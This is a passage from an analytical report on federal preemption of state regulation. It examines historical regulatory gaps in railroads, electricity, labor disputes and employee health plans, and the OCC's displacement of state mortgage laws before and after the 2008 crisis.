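The federal government acted before the states on nuclear power. Congress made atomic energy a federal monopoly in 1946, then allowed private companies to build reactors under federal licenses in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. In 1974, after accidents including a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966, Congress created a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant, and Fu and Phillips-Robins doubt that most state agencies could do comparable work.

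The Supreme Court treats nuclear safety as a field that federal law occupies, as Adkins and colleagues note. States therefore cannot set stricter safety rules of their own. When Minnesota tried to limit radioactive releases from one plant more tightly than the federal government did, a federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the state had no power to do so.

Bullock (2025) points out in *AI Federalism* that many state laws on nuclear plants survived federal preemption. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste, because it accepted that the state's reasons were economic. The federal regulator also needed local help to protect people living near the plants. New York refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which never opened commercially.

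Federal control has not always pleased the industry either. Fu and Phillips-Robins mention criticism that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission slows innovation more than safety requires. A company that asks for a single national regulator may get one stricter than most states would have been.

### Does Congress usually supply a replacement?

Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress "does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement". In all five cases they examined, Congress either wrote a federal rule or gave an agency the job of regulating. Bullock reaches a similar conclusion from a wider group of technologies that includes railroads, electricity and telecommunications. Nash also had the impression that null preemption, in which no federal rule replaces state law, had been rare. Airline deregulation and the federal ban on certain internet taxes are exceptions, but Bullock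 notes that Congress confined each to a narrow, well-understood subject.

The conclusion is probably right about what Congress writes into its statutes, but it is less reassuring about how well people were protected afterwards. Congress required a replacement for Vermont's GM labels, but shoppers waited more than five years for it. CAN-SPAM took effect on time but contained no substitute for California's consent rule.

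Congress also risked a regulatory gap in 1990, when it barred every state, including California, from setting emission standards for new locomotives and for smaller engines used in farming and construction. The National Research Council explains that neither the EPA nor the states regulated such engines much at the time. The EPA did not issue standards for locomotives until the late 1990s. The ban removed few existing protections, but it stopped states from adding new ones before the EPA acted.

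State officials saw this danger long ago. In the survey by the U.S. Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, they gave high ratings to laws that let states act wherever no federal standard was in effect.

The historical evidence could also easily have missed an obscure law that left a gap. Fu and Phillips-Robins, like Bullock, chose prominent technologies instead of sampling from the hundreds of preemption statutes. Fu and Phillips-Robins also treat a federal replacement as a constitutional requirement, which depends on the stronger reading of *Murphy*. If the weaker reading is right, Congress has usually supplied a replacement by choice and could decide not to.

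### How state laws prompt federal ones

Carmakers and food companies both turned to Congress when several states were preparing to regulate them. A company can treat one strict state as a special case, but once a dozen states have different rules, redesigning a product for each may cost more than obeying a demanding national rule. Industry then has a reason to support federal regulation it would otherwise oppose.

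DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, use the term "defensive preemption" for industry seeking a federal law in response to state laws. They add that state laws also lead environmental groups to lobby Congress, because even a large number of state laws leaves those groups unsatisfied. Industry seeks a ceiling and environmental groups often prefer a floor, but both now want a federal law, which makes one more likely to pass. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time for a deal is after state laws have begun to conflict and before they have become entrenched.

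Hills argues in *Against Preemption* (2007) that this process improves debate in Congress. Members tend to avoid controversial subjects and concentrate on helping their constituents. When a state regulates an industry, its companies ask Congress for relief, which forces members to consider the subject. Hills therefore wants courts to leave state laws in force unless Congress has clearly displaced them. Companies would then have to seek preemption from Congress, where their opponents could use publicity to fight it. If courts found preemption more readily, companies could often win without a debate in Congress.

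California's email law and Vermont's labeling law both helped bring about federal legislation, but residents of both states ended up with less protection than their own legislatures had voted for. Legislators who pass a strict state law in the hope of prompting a national one risk having Congress replace it with something weaker.

State laws may also fail to produce any federal law, which is a more serious problem for the theory. DeShazo and Freeman's main example was climate change. The federal government had done little about greenhouse gases, and many states had stepped in, as Carlson describes in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*. Some states required utilities to use renewable energy, and others capped emissions from power plants. Industry began to seek a uniform federal law, as the theory predicts. DeShazo and Freeman expected Congress to pass one soon that would cap total emissions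 and let companies trade permits. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it, and Congress has not enacted one since.

The theory explains why companies ask for a federal law better than it explains whether Congress passes one. Industry and environmental groups may both want Congress to act but disagree about how strict the law should be, and a minority of senators can block most bills. Congress did act on cars and nutrition labels, so those examples make state pressure look more likely to produce a federal law than it is.

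Farber (2025) observes that the federal government began regulating carbon emissions under the Clean Air Act only because of lawsuits that state governments had supported. Defenders of the theory could cite this as evidence that states can bring about federal regulation. But the states could bring those suits because Congress had already passed a statute broad enough to cover greenhouse gases. Without such a statute, a state can pass its own law and lobby Congress, but there is no federal duty for it to enforce in court.

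## What happened when no government could regulate?

Congress has usually written a federal rule when it preempted state law, but on at least four subjects the states lost their power to regulate before a working federal rule existed. For railroads and electricity, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution barred state regulation under the dormant Commerce Clause, and Congress had not yet acted. For labor disputes and employee health plans, federal statutes displaced state law where no federal agency was doing the same job.

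### Railroads

In the 1870s several Midwestern states set maximum railroad rates, and in 1877 the Supreme Court upheld their power to do so. Illinois also made it illegal to charge as much for a short trip as for a longer one. Railroads often did this because they had competitors in large towns and none in small ones. The Wabash railway charged one shipper $39 to carry 26,000 pounds from Peoria to New York City. It charged another $65 for the same weight from Gilman, which is 86 miles closer.

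On October 25, 1886, the Supreme Court held in *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* that Illinois could not apply its railroad rate law to a trip that ended in another state. Illinois could still regulate trips within its borders, but no government could regulate the price of a trip from Gilman, Illinois, to New York. Three justices dissented. According to an encyclopedia entry on the case, they thought the law affected interstate commerce only incidentally and would have let Illinois enforce it until Congress said otherwise.

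The gap lasted just over three months. *Interstate Commerce Act*, another reference entry, recounts that Congress had considered more than 150 railroad bills in nearly twenty years. It had enacted none because, according to the account published by Oxford University Press, it could not reconcile the demands of railroads, large shippers and small shippers. But by the time of the decision, the House and Senate had each passed a bill and only had to settle their differences. President Grover Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act on February 4, 1887, and its rules took effect two months later. The act required "reasonable and just" rates, restricted the practice that Illinois had banned, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to oversee the railroads.

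The new commission was too weak to stop railroads from giving secret rebates to big shippers, and according to a history textbook from Macmillan, it mattered more in its early decades as a precedent than as a watchdog. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that the commission had no power to set rates and read the ban on overcharging for short trips so narrowly that the ban had little effect. Congress did not give the commission power to set maximum rates until 1906. Throughout this period states could not regulate interstate rates, so shippers in towns like Gilman waited about twenty years for a regulator that could lower their rates.

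It is unclear how much shippers lost. Their states might not have protected them well, since the National Archives describes the period's state railroad commissions as ineffective and sometimes corrupt. An Illinois commission would also have struggled to set a fair price for a trip that lay mostly in other states. The case for a national rule was strong, but the Court removed the state rules before Congress had replaced them.

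### Electricity

Early power companies served a single town or city, and state commissions regulated what they charged. As transmission improved, companies began to sell power to one another across state lines. Under a 1917 contract, the Narragansett Electric Lighting Company of Rhode Island supplied a company in Attleboro, Massachusetts, at a fixed price. After costs rose, Rhode Island's commission found that Narragansett was losing money on the contract and that this hurt its other customers, so it ordered Narragansett to charge the Attleboro company more.

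On January 3, 1927, in *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Company*, the Supreme Court struck down the order as a direct burden on interstate commerce. Massachusetts could not set the price either. The Court said only Congress could regulate such sales, but Congress had given no federal agency the power to do so. Lawyers came to call this the "Attleboro gap", a name Smith (2016) still used in testimony to the House of Representatives.

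The gap covered a small but growing share of the country's electricity. A Harvard survey found that 9.06% of the power generated in 1926 crossed a state line, according to a 1930 article that Public Utilities Fortnightly reprinted in *Federal vs. State Regulation in 1930* (2022). States could still regulate what households paid their local company, but if that company bought power from another state, they could not change the wholesale price, which was part of the company's costs.

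There is little direct evidence of harm. In Rhode Island, Narragansett's other customers risked paying for the losses on the Attleboro contract, while customers in Massachusetts benefited from cheap power. *Remarks 70th Anniversary* (2005), a speech marking seventy years of federal regulation, jokes about the idea that a struggling economy had suffered because nobody could force an electric company to raise its rates. The joke is fair about the original dispute but less fair about the regulatory gap as a whole, because commissions were equally unable to lower a wholesale price that was too high.

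State regulators themselves pressed Congress to fill the gap, as Pfeffer (1984) explains in *The Narragansett Doctrine*. They could not recover the power the Court had taken from them, so a federal regulator was the best they could get. Congress acted in August 1935, more than eight and a half years after the decision, in a larger law that also broke up the holding companies that controlled many utilities. The part now known as the Federal Power Act let the Federal Power Commission regulate interstate wholesale sales. As Bullock notes, it left retail sales and transmission within a state to the states. Congress waited until 1938 to pass a similar law for natural gas.

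The Supreme Court later abandoned the constitutional rule behind the gap in *Arkansas Electric* (1983). It stopped asking whether a state's regulation of wholesale power was a "direct" burden on interstate commerce and applied its usual dormant Commerce Clause test instead. *Attleboro Revisited*, a law journal article from the same year, discusses this change. The change made little practical difference to most interstate sales, because the Federal Power Act had already put them under federal control.

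### Labor disputes

The NLRB, the federal labor board, had power over almost any dispute that affected interstate commerce, but it never used all of that power. In 1950 it published minimum dollar amounts of interstate business below which it would usually decline a case, and it raised them in 1954. Some state courts and labor boards took the cases it declined, while courts elsewhere held that the states had no power to do so.

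One such case involved a small manufacturer in Salt Lake City that made photographic equipment for the Air Force. The United Steelworkers won an NLRB-certified election there, then accused the owner, Guss, of unfair labor practices. Before the NLRB had dealt with the charges, it raised its minimums for taking cases. Six days later, an NLRB official turned the case down because the business was mainly local. The union took nearly the same charges to Utah's labor board, which ruled for the union.

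In *Guss v. Utah Labor Relations Board* (1957), the Supreme Court held that Utah had no power to hear the case. Chief Justice Earl Warren relied on a 1947 amendment to federal labor law that let the NLRB hand cases to a state agency by formal agreement if the state's law was consistent with federal law. Warren read this as the only way for a state to take such cases, and the NLRB had never made an agreement because it had found no state that qualified. Utah warned that the ruling would create "a vast no-man's-land" in which nobody could regulate. Warren conceded that Utah might be right but concluded that the Court had to respect Congress's choice of uniformity.

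Justice Harold Burton, joined by Justice Tom Clark, dissented. He argued that the states already had power over disputes that the NLRB declined and that Congress had added the provision to encourage cooperation, not to take this power away. Congress knew that the NLRB could not hear every case because it had never given the agency enough money. In 1947 nearly 40 states had no labor agency or comprehensive labor law, so they could not have qualified for an agreement. Burton found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to leave so many disputes without a forum and had never said so. The NLRB had also sided with the states.

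Burton's reading would have avoided the gap, but Warren had a good argument from the text. Congress had required a state's law to match federal law before the NLRB could hand over a case. If the NLRB could do the same by declining the case, a state could decide it under quite different rules, and the condition would mean little. Both opinions depended on guesses about a problem Congress had not addressed clearly.

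The ruling could hurt either side in a dispute. In Utah, a union lost an order against an employer. In two cases decided the same day, from Ohio and California, employers lost state court orders against picketing. Logan (1958) concluded in *Pre-emption and Non-regulation* that states could no longer deal with unfair labor practices in the no-man's-land, except for certain wrongs such as violence. The Court acknowledged in *Guss* that nobody knew how many disputes this affected, and the NLRB's own members disagreed about how many cases the higher minimums would exclude.

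Congress had known about the problem since at least 1954, when a Senate committee described a "legal vacuum" that left injured parties with nowhere to seek relief. The committee proposed letting states take cases the NLRB declined, but the Senate sent the bill back to committee. After *Guss*, senators introduced new bills to reverse the decision. Logan thought they would be hard to pass because any bill to amend the main labor law attracted proposals for more sweeping changes. He preferred that the NLRB take every case within its power, which would have required a larger budget. In 1958 the NLRB lowered its minimums and accepted more cases, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

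Congress closed this gap in September 1959, two and a half years after *Guss*, as part of a broad law on union corruption. States could now take any dispute that the NLRB declined, and they did not have to follow federal law. The amendment also barred the NLRB from declining kinds of cases that it would have accepted on August 1, 1959. But a worker whose case the NLRB declined might still have nowhere to complain if the state had no labor law.

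### Employee health plans

Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) in 1974, mainly to protect pensions. The law also covered employer health benefits and displaced state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. It left state insurance law in place but barred states from treating a benefit plan as an insurance company. Some large employers paid their workers' medical bills directly instead of buying insurance, and Congress apparently wanted to stop states from regulating those employers as insurers.

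State insurance laws require insurers to hold reserves so that they can pay claims. ERISA set funding standards for pensions but none for health plans. A health plan that paid claims from its own funds and counted as an employee benefit plan therefore did not have to hold reserves under either state or federal law.

This lack of regulation attracted promoters of pooled health plans, which combined the workers of many small companies. Pooling had a legitimate purpose, since a large group can usually get cheaper coverage than a small one, and many pools bought a policy from a licensed insurer. *The Regulation of Multiple Employer Trusts* (Scallet, 1983) describes a new kind of pool that appeared in 1975 and promised to pay claims from its own fund. Its promoters told state regulators that it was an ERISA plan and therefore exempt from insurance law. They could charge less than insurers because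 they didn't keep adequate reserves, and some also took large fees. When the fund ran out of money, workers were left with unpaid medical bills.

Most of these plans were not exempt. ERISA covers plans that employers or workers' organizations set up, but these were mostly businesses that promoters had set up for profit. The Department of Labor took this view, and courts generally agreed. But a state often had to win the argument before it could inspect a plan's records, and some state courts preferred to wait for the department to rule. One promoter closed and reopened five times in five states.

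Promoters also redesigned their plans to fit the definition. In 1977 one promoter created a committee of employers that would supposedly control the trust. Some employers in the plan later testified that they did not know who was on the committee. A federal court ruled against the trust in 1981, mainly because a contract left the promoter's company in charge of the trust's records. The court accepted much of the new structure otherwise, so the industry treated the ruling as a victory.

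The federal government did not fill the gap either. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that an employer that only bought health insurance for its workers had not created an ERISA plan. Scallet says this ruling nearly stopped the Labor Department's enforcement against pooled plans. State officials accused the department of neglecting the problem. A House committee had been reluctant to change the law and urged regulators to use their existing powers.

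State insurance commissioners told Congress in 1978 that thirty self-funded pools covered about three million people. At least five had become insolvent in the previous eighteen months, and the first two had left more than $7.5 million in unpaid claims. In California, 45 pooled plans closed between 1977 and 1982, and 18 of them left claims unpaid. In January 1983, more than eight years after passing ERISA, Congress amended it to let states apply their insurance laws, with some limits, even to pooled plans that ERISA covered.

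### Why the trouble with health plans continued

The largest recorded losses came after this repair. Congress's investigative arm, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), reported in *Employee Benefits* (1992) that pooled plans had left at least 398,000 people with more than $123 million in unpaid claims. The average was about $310 per person, though someone with a long hospital stay could owe far more. Accounts of the report differ on the period it covers. GAO's abstract mentions 1988 to 1990, while Labor Secretary Robert Reich, cited in *Fraudulent practices involving underwriting*, gave January 1988 to June 1991.

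*States Need More Department of Labor Help to Regulate Multiple Employer Welfare Arrangements* (McDonald, 1991) presented Congress with early results from GAO's survey of insurance regulators in every state and the District of Columbia. The states estimated unpaid claims at $132 million and had recovered only $10 million. Eighty percent said that pooled plans still claimed to be exempt from state law. The states won almost every time, but 13 had to go to court, and officials in one state said that fraudulent plans used this claim to gain time and collect more premiums.

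The amendment had also left some exemptions in place. States could not apply insurance law to a single employer's own plan or to a genuine union plan, so promoters claimed to run one of these instead. In Florida, some plans sold "associate memberships" in a union to people with no other connection to it. In South Carolina, a company hired the employees of several businesses, leased them back, and said it was a single employer. Both states asked the Department of Labor in the fall of 1990 whether these arrangements were exempt, and neither had received an answer by the following June. A handbook from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners lists another version, in which a supposed employer enrolled its customers as "agents".

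Regulators also had trouble finding the plans. More than 70% of states said they learned of a pooled plan only when somebody complained, and by then the plan might have no money left. A legitimate insurer needs a license before it sells coverage, but promoters who claimed to be exempt did not apply for one. Most states wanted a federal registry of these plans, but a bill to create one failed in 1990. Congress authorized annual reports from certain pooled plans in 1996, and the Labor Department first required them in May 2000. GAO had also recommended that the department answer questions about preemption faster, but the department never carried out the recommendation, citing a lack of resources.

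Preemption was not the only cause of these failures. In *Multiple Employer Welfare Arrangements* (1992), Leibowitz, Damberg and Eyre found that pooled plans attracted people with high medical costs because they did not assess applicants carefully enough. Such a plan could fail even if its managers were honest, and the GAO totals do not separate honest failures from fraud. State reserve rules would have limited the damage in both cases, though. The Commonwealth Fund notes that workers in failed plans also had less protection than an insurer's customers. When a licensed insurer fails, a state guaranty fund usually pays at least part of its claims, but these funds generally do not cover self-funded pools.

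Unlicensed health coverage remained a problem long after the legal gap had closed. GAO's *Private Health Insurance* (2004) counted 144 unauthorized sellers between 2000 and 2002, a broader group than the pooled plans in the earlier survey. The sellers left at least $252 million in unpaid claims, of which authorities had recovered about 21% by 2003. Some would have cheated customers under any law, but an exemption that is hard to interpret gives them an excuse that state regulators must spend time disproving.

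### Comparing the four gaps

The dates below run from the decision or statute that barred the states to the law that ended the gap.

| Subject | How long the gap lasted | Recorded harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | October 1886 to February 1887, just over three months | Higher rates for some shorter trips; no total | Congress created a federal regulator, which could not set rates until 1906 |
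| Electricity | January 1927 to August 1935, over eight and a half years | A utility selling at a loss, at the risk of its other customers; no total | Congress gave a federal commission power over interstate wholesale sales |
| Labor disputes | March 1957 to September 1959, two and a half years | An unknown number of disputes with no forum | Congress let states take cases that the NLRB declined |
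| Employee health plans | September 1974 to January 1983, over eight years | More than $7.5 million unpaid by two plans before 1983; 398,000 people owed more than $123 million after it | Congress let states apply their insurance laws; federal reporting began in 2000 |

The length of a gap depended more on Congress than on the amount of harm. The railroad gap closed quickly because both houses had already passed bills, while the health gap lasted eight years despite repeated warnings about insolvent plans. Congress closed the labor and health gaps by returning power to the states, which took years even though it did not require designing a new federal system.

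Four selected cases cannot show how often a gap causes harm, because a gap that causes no trouble leads to no lawsuits or hearings and so leaves fewer records. One possible example is that ERISA does not require a single employer that pays its workers' medical bills directly to hold reserves, and it bars states from requiring them. A list of known regulatory failures would probably omit this gap. It has lasted since 1974 but is much less notorious than the one that pooled plans exploited, perhaps because an employer has to face its own workers if it fails to pay.

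## Did preempting state mortgage laws worsen the 2008 crisis?

In 2004, as risky home lending was growing fast, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) exempted national banks from most state mortgage laws. This is a harder case than the pooled health plans because the banks still had a federal regulator, the OCC itself. The exemption probably made some of their lending riskier and the 2008 financial crisis somewhat worse. It was not the main cause, since the crisis also hit states that had no strong law for the OCC to displace.

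### How state mortgage laws lost their reach

Congress began overriding state mortgage law when inflation was high. By 1980, market interest rates had risen above the maximum that many states allowed, so lenders there could not profitably make home loans. That year Congress overrode state limits on interest rates for most first mortgages and set no federal limit in their place. In 1982 it let lenders offer adjustable-rate mortgages and other unconventional loans even where state law prohibited them. Each law gave states three years to opt out.

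These laws helped make subprime lending possible. Subprime loans go to borrowers with poor credit, at higher rates to cover the greater risk of default. Some lenders added harmful terms, such as a large penalty for repaying early, or never checked whether the borrower could afford the payments. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 restricted the terms of very expensive mortgages. But *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) notes that virtually no mortgages made in the years before the crisis were expensive enough for the act to cover.

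North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory lending in 1999. By the end of 2007, thirty states had such laws, according to *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* by White, Reid and colleagues. Most followed the design of the 1994 federal act, and the stronger ones covered more loans or restricted more terms. Eight states' laws covered no more loans than the federal act, and several of those states passed them to stop their own cities from adopting stricter rules.

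Federal regulators exempted the lenders they supervised from most state mortgage laws. The Office of Thrift Supervision did this in 1996 for federally chartered savings institutions, or thrifts. In August 2003 the OCC declared that Georgia's new law did not apply to National City Bank or its subsidiaries, which included the subprime lender First Franklin. A general OCC rule that took effect on February 12, 2004, extended the exemption to all national banks and the subsidiaries through which they lent.

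In *Watters v. Wachovia* (April 2007), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that Michigan could not register and inspect Wachovia Mortgage, a national bank's subsidiary. The subprime market was already collapsing by then, so the decision cannot have encouraged many of the loans that later failed.

National banks still had to follow federal rules. The OCC examined them and could order them to change their practices. Its 2004 rule prohibited them from making loans based mainly on a home's value without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. But Ding and colleagues describe the federal system as less strict than the state laws it displaced and less transparent to outsiders. Federal rules did not restrict many of the loan terms that strong state laws did. This resembles what Nash calls a regulatory-preemptive mismatch, except that the OCC displaced the state laws deliberately. The OCC could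 have tightened its own controls without waiting for Congress, so the vacuum was not complete.

### Did national banks' loans default more often?

Ding and colleagues studied about 1.07 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2006. All were subprime or slightly safer loans that lenders had packaged and sold to investors. About 23% of the borrowers defaulted, which the researchers defined as falling at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

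The first comparison was between national banks' loans in states with strong mortgage laws and those in states without them. Among fixed-rate refinance loans made in 2002 and 2003, the odds of default were 35% lower in the strong-law states (an odds ratio of 0.653). Among those made in 2005 and 2006, after the OCC's rule, the odds were only 21% lower (0.786).

Something else might have changed in the strong-law states, such as their housing markets. To allow for this, the researchers used independent mortgage companies, which are lenders that take no deposits. These companies lent in the same places but still had to obey state law. Their odds of default in strong-law states, measured against the same national-bank loans elsewhere, hardly moved, going from 1.001 to 1.003. Dividing one change by the other gives the estimated effect of preemption:

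(0.786 ÷ 0.653) ÷ (1.003 ÷ 1.001) ≈ 1.20

By this measure, preemption raised the odds of default on these loans by about 20%. The estimates also adjust for borrowers' credit scores, loan size relative to home value, house prices and unemployment. The results for other kinds of loan were quite different.

| Type of loan | Share of sample | Estimated effect on odds of default, loans made in 2004 | Loans made in 2005–06 |
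|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate refinance | 17% | +20% | +20% |
| Adjustable-rate refinance | 31% | +1% | 0% |
| Fixed-rate purchase | 13% | +2% | −10% |
| Adjustable-rate purchase | 38% | −23% | −31% |

Ding and colleagues had expected the effect to be strongest for refinancing because state laws restricted those loans most, and North Carolina's covered only refinancing at the time. The laws' focus on refinancing could explain an effect near zero for loans to buy a home, but not a 31% fall in the largest category. If state law did little to restrain either kind of lender there, their default rates should have moved together. Instead, the independents' loans got much worse, which suggests that they were a poor guide to how national banks would have behaved without preemption.

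The 20% figure also depends on measuring each group's change relative to its starting default rate. Before any adjustment for borrowers, the default rate on fixed-rate refinance loans in strong-law states rose from 2.8% to 8.7% at national banks and from 8.7% to 14.4% at independents. Both rates rose by just under six percentage points, but the national banks' rate roughly tripled while the independents' rose by about two-thirds. Preemption therefore looks harmful in relative terms and nearly neutral in absolute terms. Either measure is defensible, but a large effect should appear in both.

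The sample is also weak because it includes only loans that were still active in December 2006, which leaves out those that had already ended in repayment or foreclosure. Loans from 2002 and 2003, which show how banks behaved before the rule, make up only 8% of the sample.

*The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), the journal version of the study, reports the most robust increase in default risk among adjustable-rate refinance loans, where the 2010 report had found almost none. Both versions point to more defaults in refinancing, where state law had been strictest. But the effect is hard to measure precisely, because the strongest result shifted from one kind of loan to another when the researchers revised their analysis. The 2012 article calls the findings "initial evidence".

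The same researchers found in a companion report that a typical state law cut neighborhood default rates by as much as 18%, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Columbia Law School study finds*. If so, exempting a large group of lenders from such laws would probably cause some harm.

### How competitors responded

*Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) examined loan terms instead of defaults. It treated the OCC's rule as a natural experiment because the rule changed the law almost exclusively for national banks in states with predatory-lending laws. After the rule, those banks made significantly more loans with prepayment penalties than national banks in states without such laws.

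An earlier draft, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015), also compared national banks with lenders the OCC did not regulate, with controls for each county in each month. A local housing boom would have affected both groups, so it could not explain a difference between them. In a revision a month later, Di Maggio and colleagues estimated that national banks had become about 14% more likely to make risky loans. They kept revising the study for several years, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

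A prepayment penalty can trap a borrower whose interest rate is about to rise. Earlier research that Ding and colleagues summarize found that refinance loans with such a penalty were 20% more likely to end in foreclosure, and that loans requiring one large payment at the end were about 50% more likely to. Unlike Ding and colleagues, Di Maggio and colleagues did not have to rely on the default rates of loans that had survived until 2006, which is an advantage. But a risky term is only an indirect sign of harm, since many borrowers with prepayment penalties repaid their loans.

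Their most important finding is that lenders the OCC did not regulate also began to offer riskier loans in counties where national banks had a larger share of the market. These lenders often let borrowers put off repaying principal, and attracted them with low introductory rates. State predatory-lending laws did not restrict such deferral, so lenders bound by these laws could still compete by taking more risk in this way.

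This is a problem for any study that uses those lenders as its comparison group. If preemption made national banks riskier and their competitors then followed, the gap between the two groups will understate the harm. That understatement may even explain some of the negative numbers in Ding and colleagues' results. Comparing national banks in different states, as the 2019 article does, largely avoids the problem.

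*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, by two of the same economists (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016), estimated that preemption increased annual lending by 11% between 2004 and 2006. It associated this with a 3.3% rise in the annual growth rate of house prices and 2.2% more jobs in local businesses that don't trade with other regions. A sharp decline followed. The extra credit reduced late payments during the boom, probably because struggling borrowers could refinance or sell, but increased them in the bust. An observer in 2006 might reasonably have judged the OCC's rule a success.

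### The OCC's defense

The OCC has argued that many of the worst loans came from lenders it did not supervise, and the evidence supports this. Independent mortgage companies made 60% of the loans that Ding and colleagues studied, and their loans were more likely to default in every category and period. In states with strong mortgage laws, 29% of the independents' adjustable-rate refinance loans from 2005 and 2006 fell at least 90 days behind, compared with 18% of the national banks'. Washington Mutual and IndyMac, two large mortgage lenders that failed in 2008, were thrifts under a different federal regulator. Their failures don't support the case for preemption, however, because that regulator had exempted thrifts from state law eight years before the OCC exempted national banks.

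National banks' share of the subprime market in states with stricter laws also grew, from 9% in 2004 to 20% in 2007, according to the Center for Responsible Lending's *Allowing national banks to ignore state lending laws encouraged risky lending*. Some of this growth came from banks buying independent lenders, which brought those lenders under the OCC's exemption. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC also switched to national charters after the rule. But many independent lenders went out of business in 2007, which would have raised the banks' share even if the banks had lent no more. Even in 2007, other lenders made about four-fifths of the subprime loans in those states.

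The finding on competition weakens the OCC's defense. If other lenders took more risks because they were losing customers to national banks, then the OCC's rule contributed to some of the bad loans made by lenders it did not supervise, though nobody knows how many. The finding also complicates the critics' argument, because state law allowed the riskier terms those lenders added. Even with authority over every lender, the states would have needed stricter laws to prevent those terms.

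Some critics blame preemption for much more. The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism* quotes Lisa Madigan, a former Illinois attorney general, who told the commission investigating the crisis that the OCC had been "particularly zealous in its efforts to thwart state authority". The essay goes too far in concluding that predation and fraud flourished without state enforcers, because states kept their authority over independent mortgage companies throughout the boom, and those companies made the loans that defaulted most.

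The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, blames the crisis on government policies that distorted the decisions of lenders and borrowers, not on deregulation. It says that mortgage lending did not take place in a regulatory vacuum. That is correct, but a regulated lender can still be free to make loans that a state has good reason to ban.

The location of foreclosures also limits how much preemption can explain. Arizona, Florida and Nevada were among the states with the most foreclosures, but Ding and colleagues classify all three as having no effective predatory-lending law of their own, so the OCC's rule displaced little there. California, which was also badly hit, did have a strong law. Preemption probably added to the losses by removing useful limits from a growing group of lenders and putting pressure on their competitors, but neither study estimates how many foreclosures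 it caused.

### What changed after the crisis

The Supreme Court restored some state power first. New York's attorney general had been investigating whether national banks broke state law by charging minority borrowers higher rates. The OCC claimed that only it could enforce such a law against a national bank, even though federal law had not displaced it. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the Court ruled five to four that a state may sue national banks to enforce its valid laws, but may not demand their records without going to court. The ruling did not revive the predatory-lending laws, which the OCC's 2004 rule still displaced.

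Congress went further in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Federal law now preempts a state consumer finance law if the state law "prevents or significantly interferes" with a national bank's use of its powers, a test from the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *Barnett Bank v. Nelson*. The OCC must judge state laws case by case and support its findings with substantial evidence, and courts give its conclusions only limited deference (National Law Review, *State AGs Oppose OCC's Bid to Pause Challenge to Rules*, 2026). Congress also declared that federal banking law does not occupy the field and ended the exemption for subsidiaries that the Court had upheld in *Watters*.

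The act also requires all mortgage lenders to check that borrowers can repay. This addresses a problem that restoring state power could not have solved, since many states had no strong law and independent companies had made so many of the bad loans. Ding and colleagues had recommended a federal floor that states could exceed, and Congress largely adopted that approach. However, a state law must still pass the *Barnett* test before it can bind a national bank.

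### The OCC's return to preemption

The current dispute is about escrow accounts, where banks hold homeowners' monthly payments toward property taxes and insurance until the bills are due. New York requires banks to pay 2% interest on these balances. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that this law could not apply to national banks because it purported to control one of their powers. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024). It told lower courts to consider the nature and degree of a state law's interference with national banks' powers and to compare the law with those in its earlier cases, but it did not decide whether New York's law was valid.

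Lower courts have since disagreed with each other. The First Circuit upheld Rhode Island's similar law, and the Ninth Circuit upheld California's, largely because of its own older decisions. On May 5, 2026, the Second Circuit again ruled against New York's. According to National Law Review's *Cantero II*, Judge Myrna Pérez dissented, arguing that the majority had returned to the approach the Supreme Court had rejected.

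In December 2025, the OCC proposed to decide for itself whether federal law preempts state escrow-interest laws. In its *Preemption Determination* (2026), issued on May 15, the agency concluded that federal law preempts those of New York and thirteen other jurisdictions, including Guam and the U.S. Virgin Islands. A companion rule lets each bank decide whether to pay interest and how much. The OCC maintains that a bank need not show that a state law costs it money, and says it relied on no technical studies or data because preemption is a question of law. Critics doubt that this approach meets the substantial evidence requirement.

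Some evidence suggests that homeowners will lose less than they might expect. The OCC cites a case study of Iowa, submitted during the comment period, which found that lenders had recovered most of the cost of mandatory interest by charging higher fees for new loans. Fees fell after Iowa repealed the requirement. But if the new rules survive, the gap on this narrow subject will be more complete than the one the OCC created in 2004, because no state will be able to require a national bank to pay interest on escrow accounts and the OCC has chosen not to require it either.

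Ten states sued in August 2026 to block the OCC's interest-on-escrow rules. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, contends that the rules let large banks keep money that should go to homeowners (Nguyen, *AG Rayfield Sues to Block Trump Administration's Lawless Handout to Big Banks*, 2026). The OCC replies that the states have shown no injury because they have not identified a bank that stopped paying interest (National Law Review, *States Oppose OCC Bid to Dismiss Mortgage Interest-on-Escrow Lawsuit*, 2026). On November 6 the agency again asked the court to pause most of the case and wait for the Supreme Court, which has asked for the federal government's views on the three escrow cases but has not agreed to hear them (National Law Review, *OCC Renews Request to Pause Multistate Challenge to Its Interest-on-Escrow Preemption Determination*, 2026).

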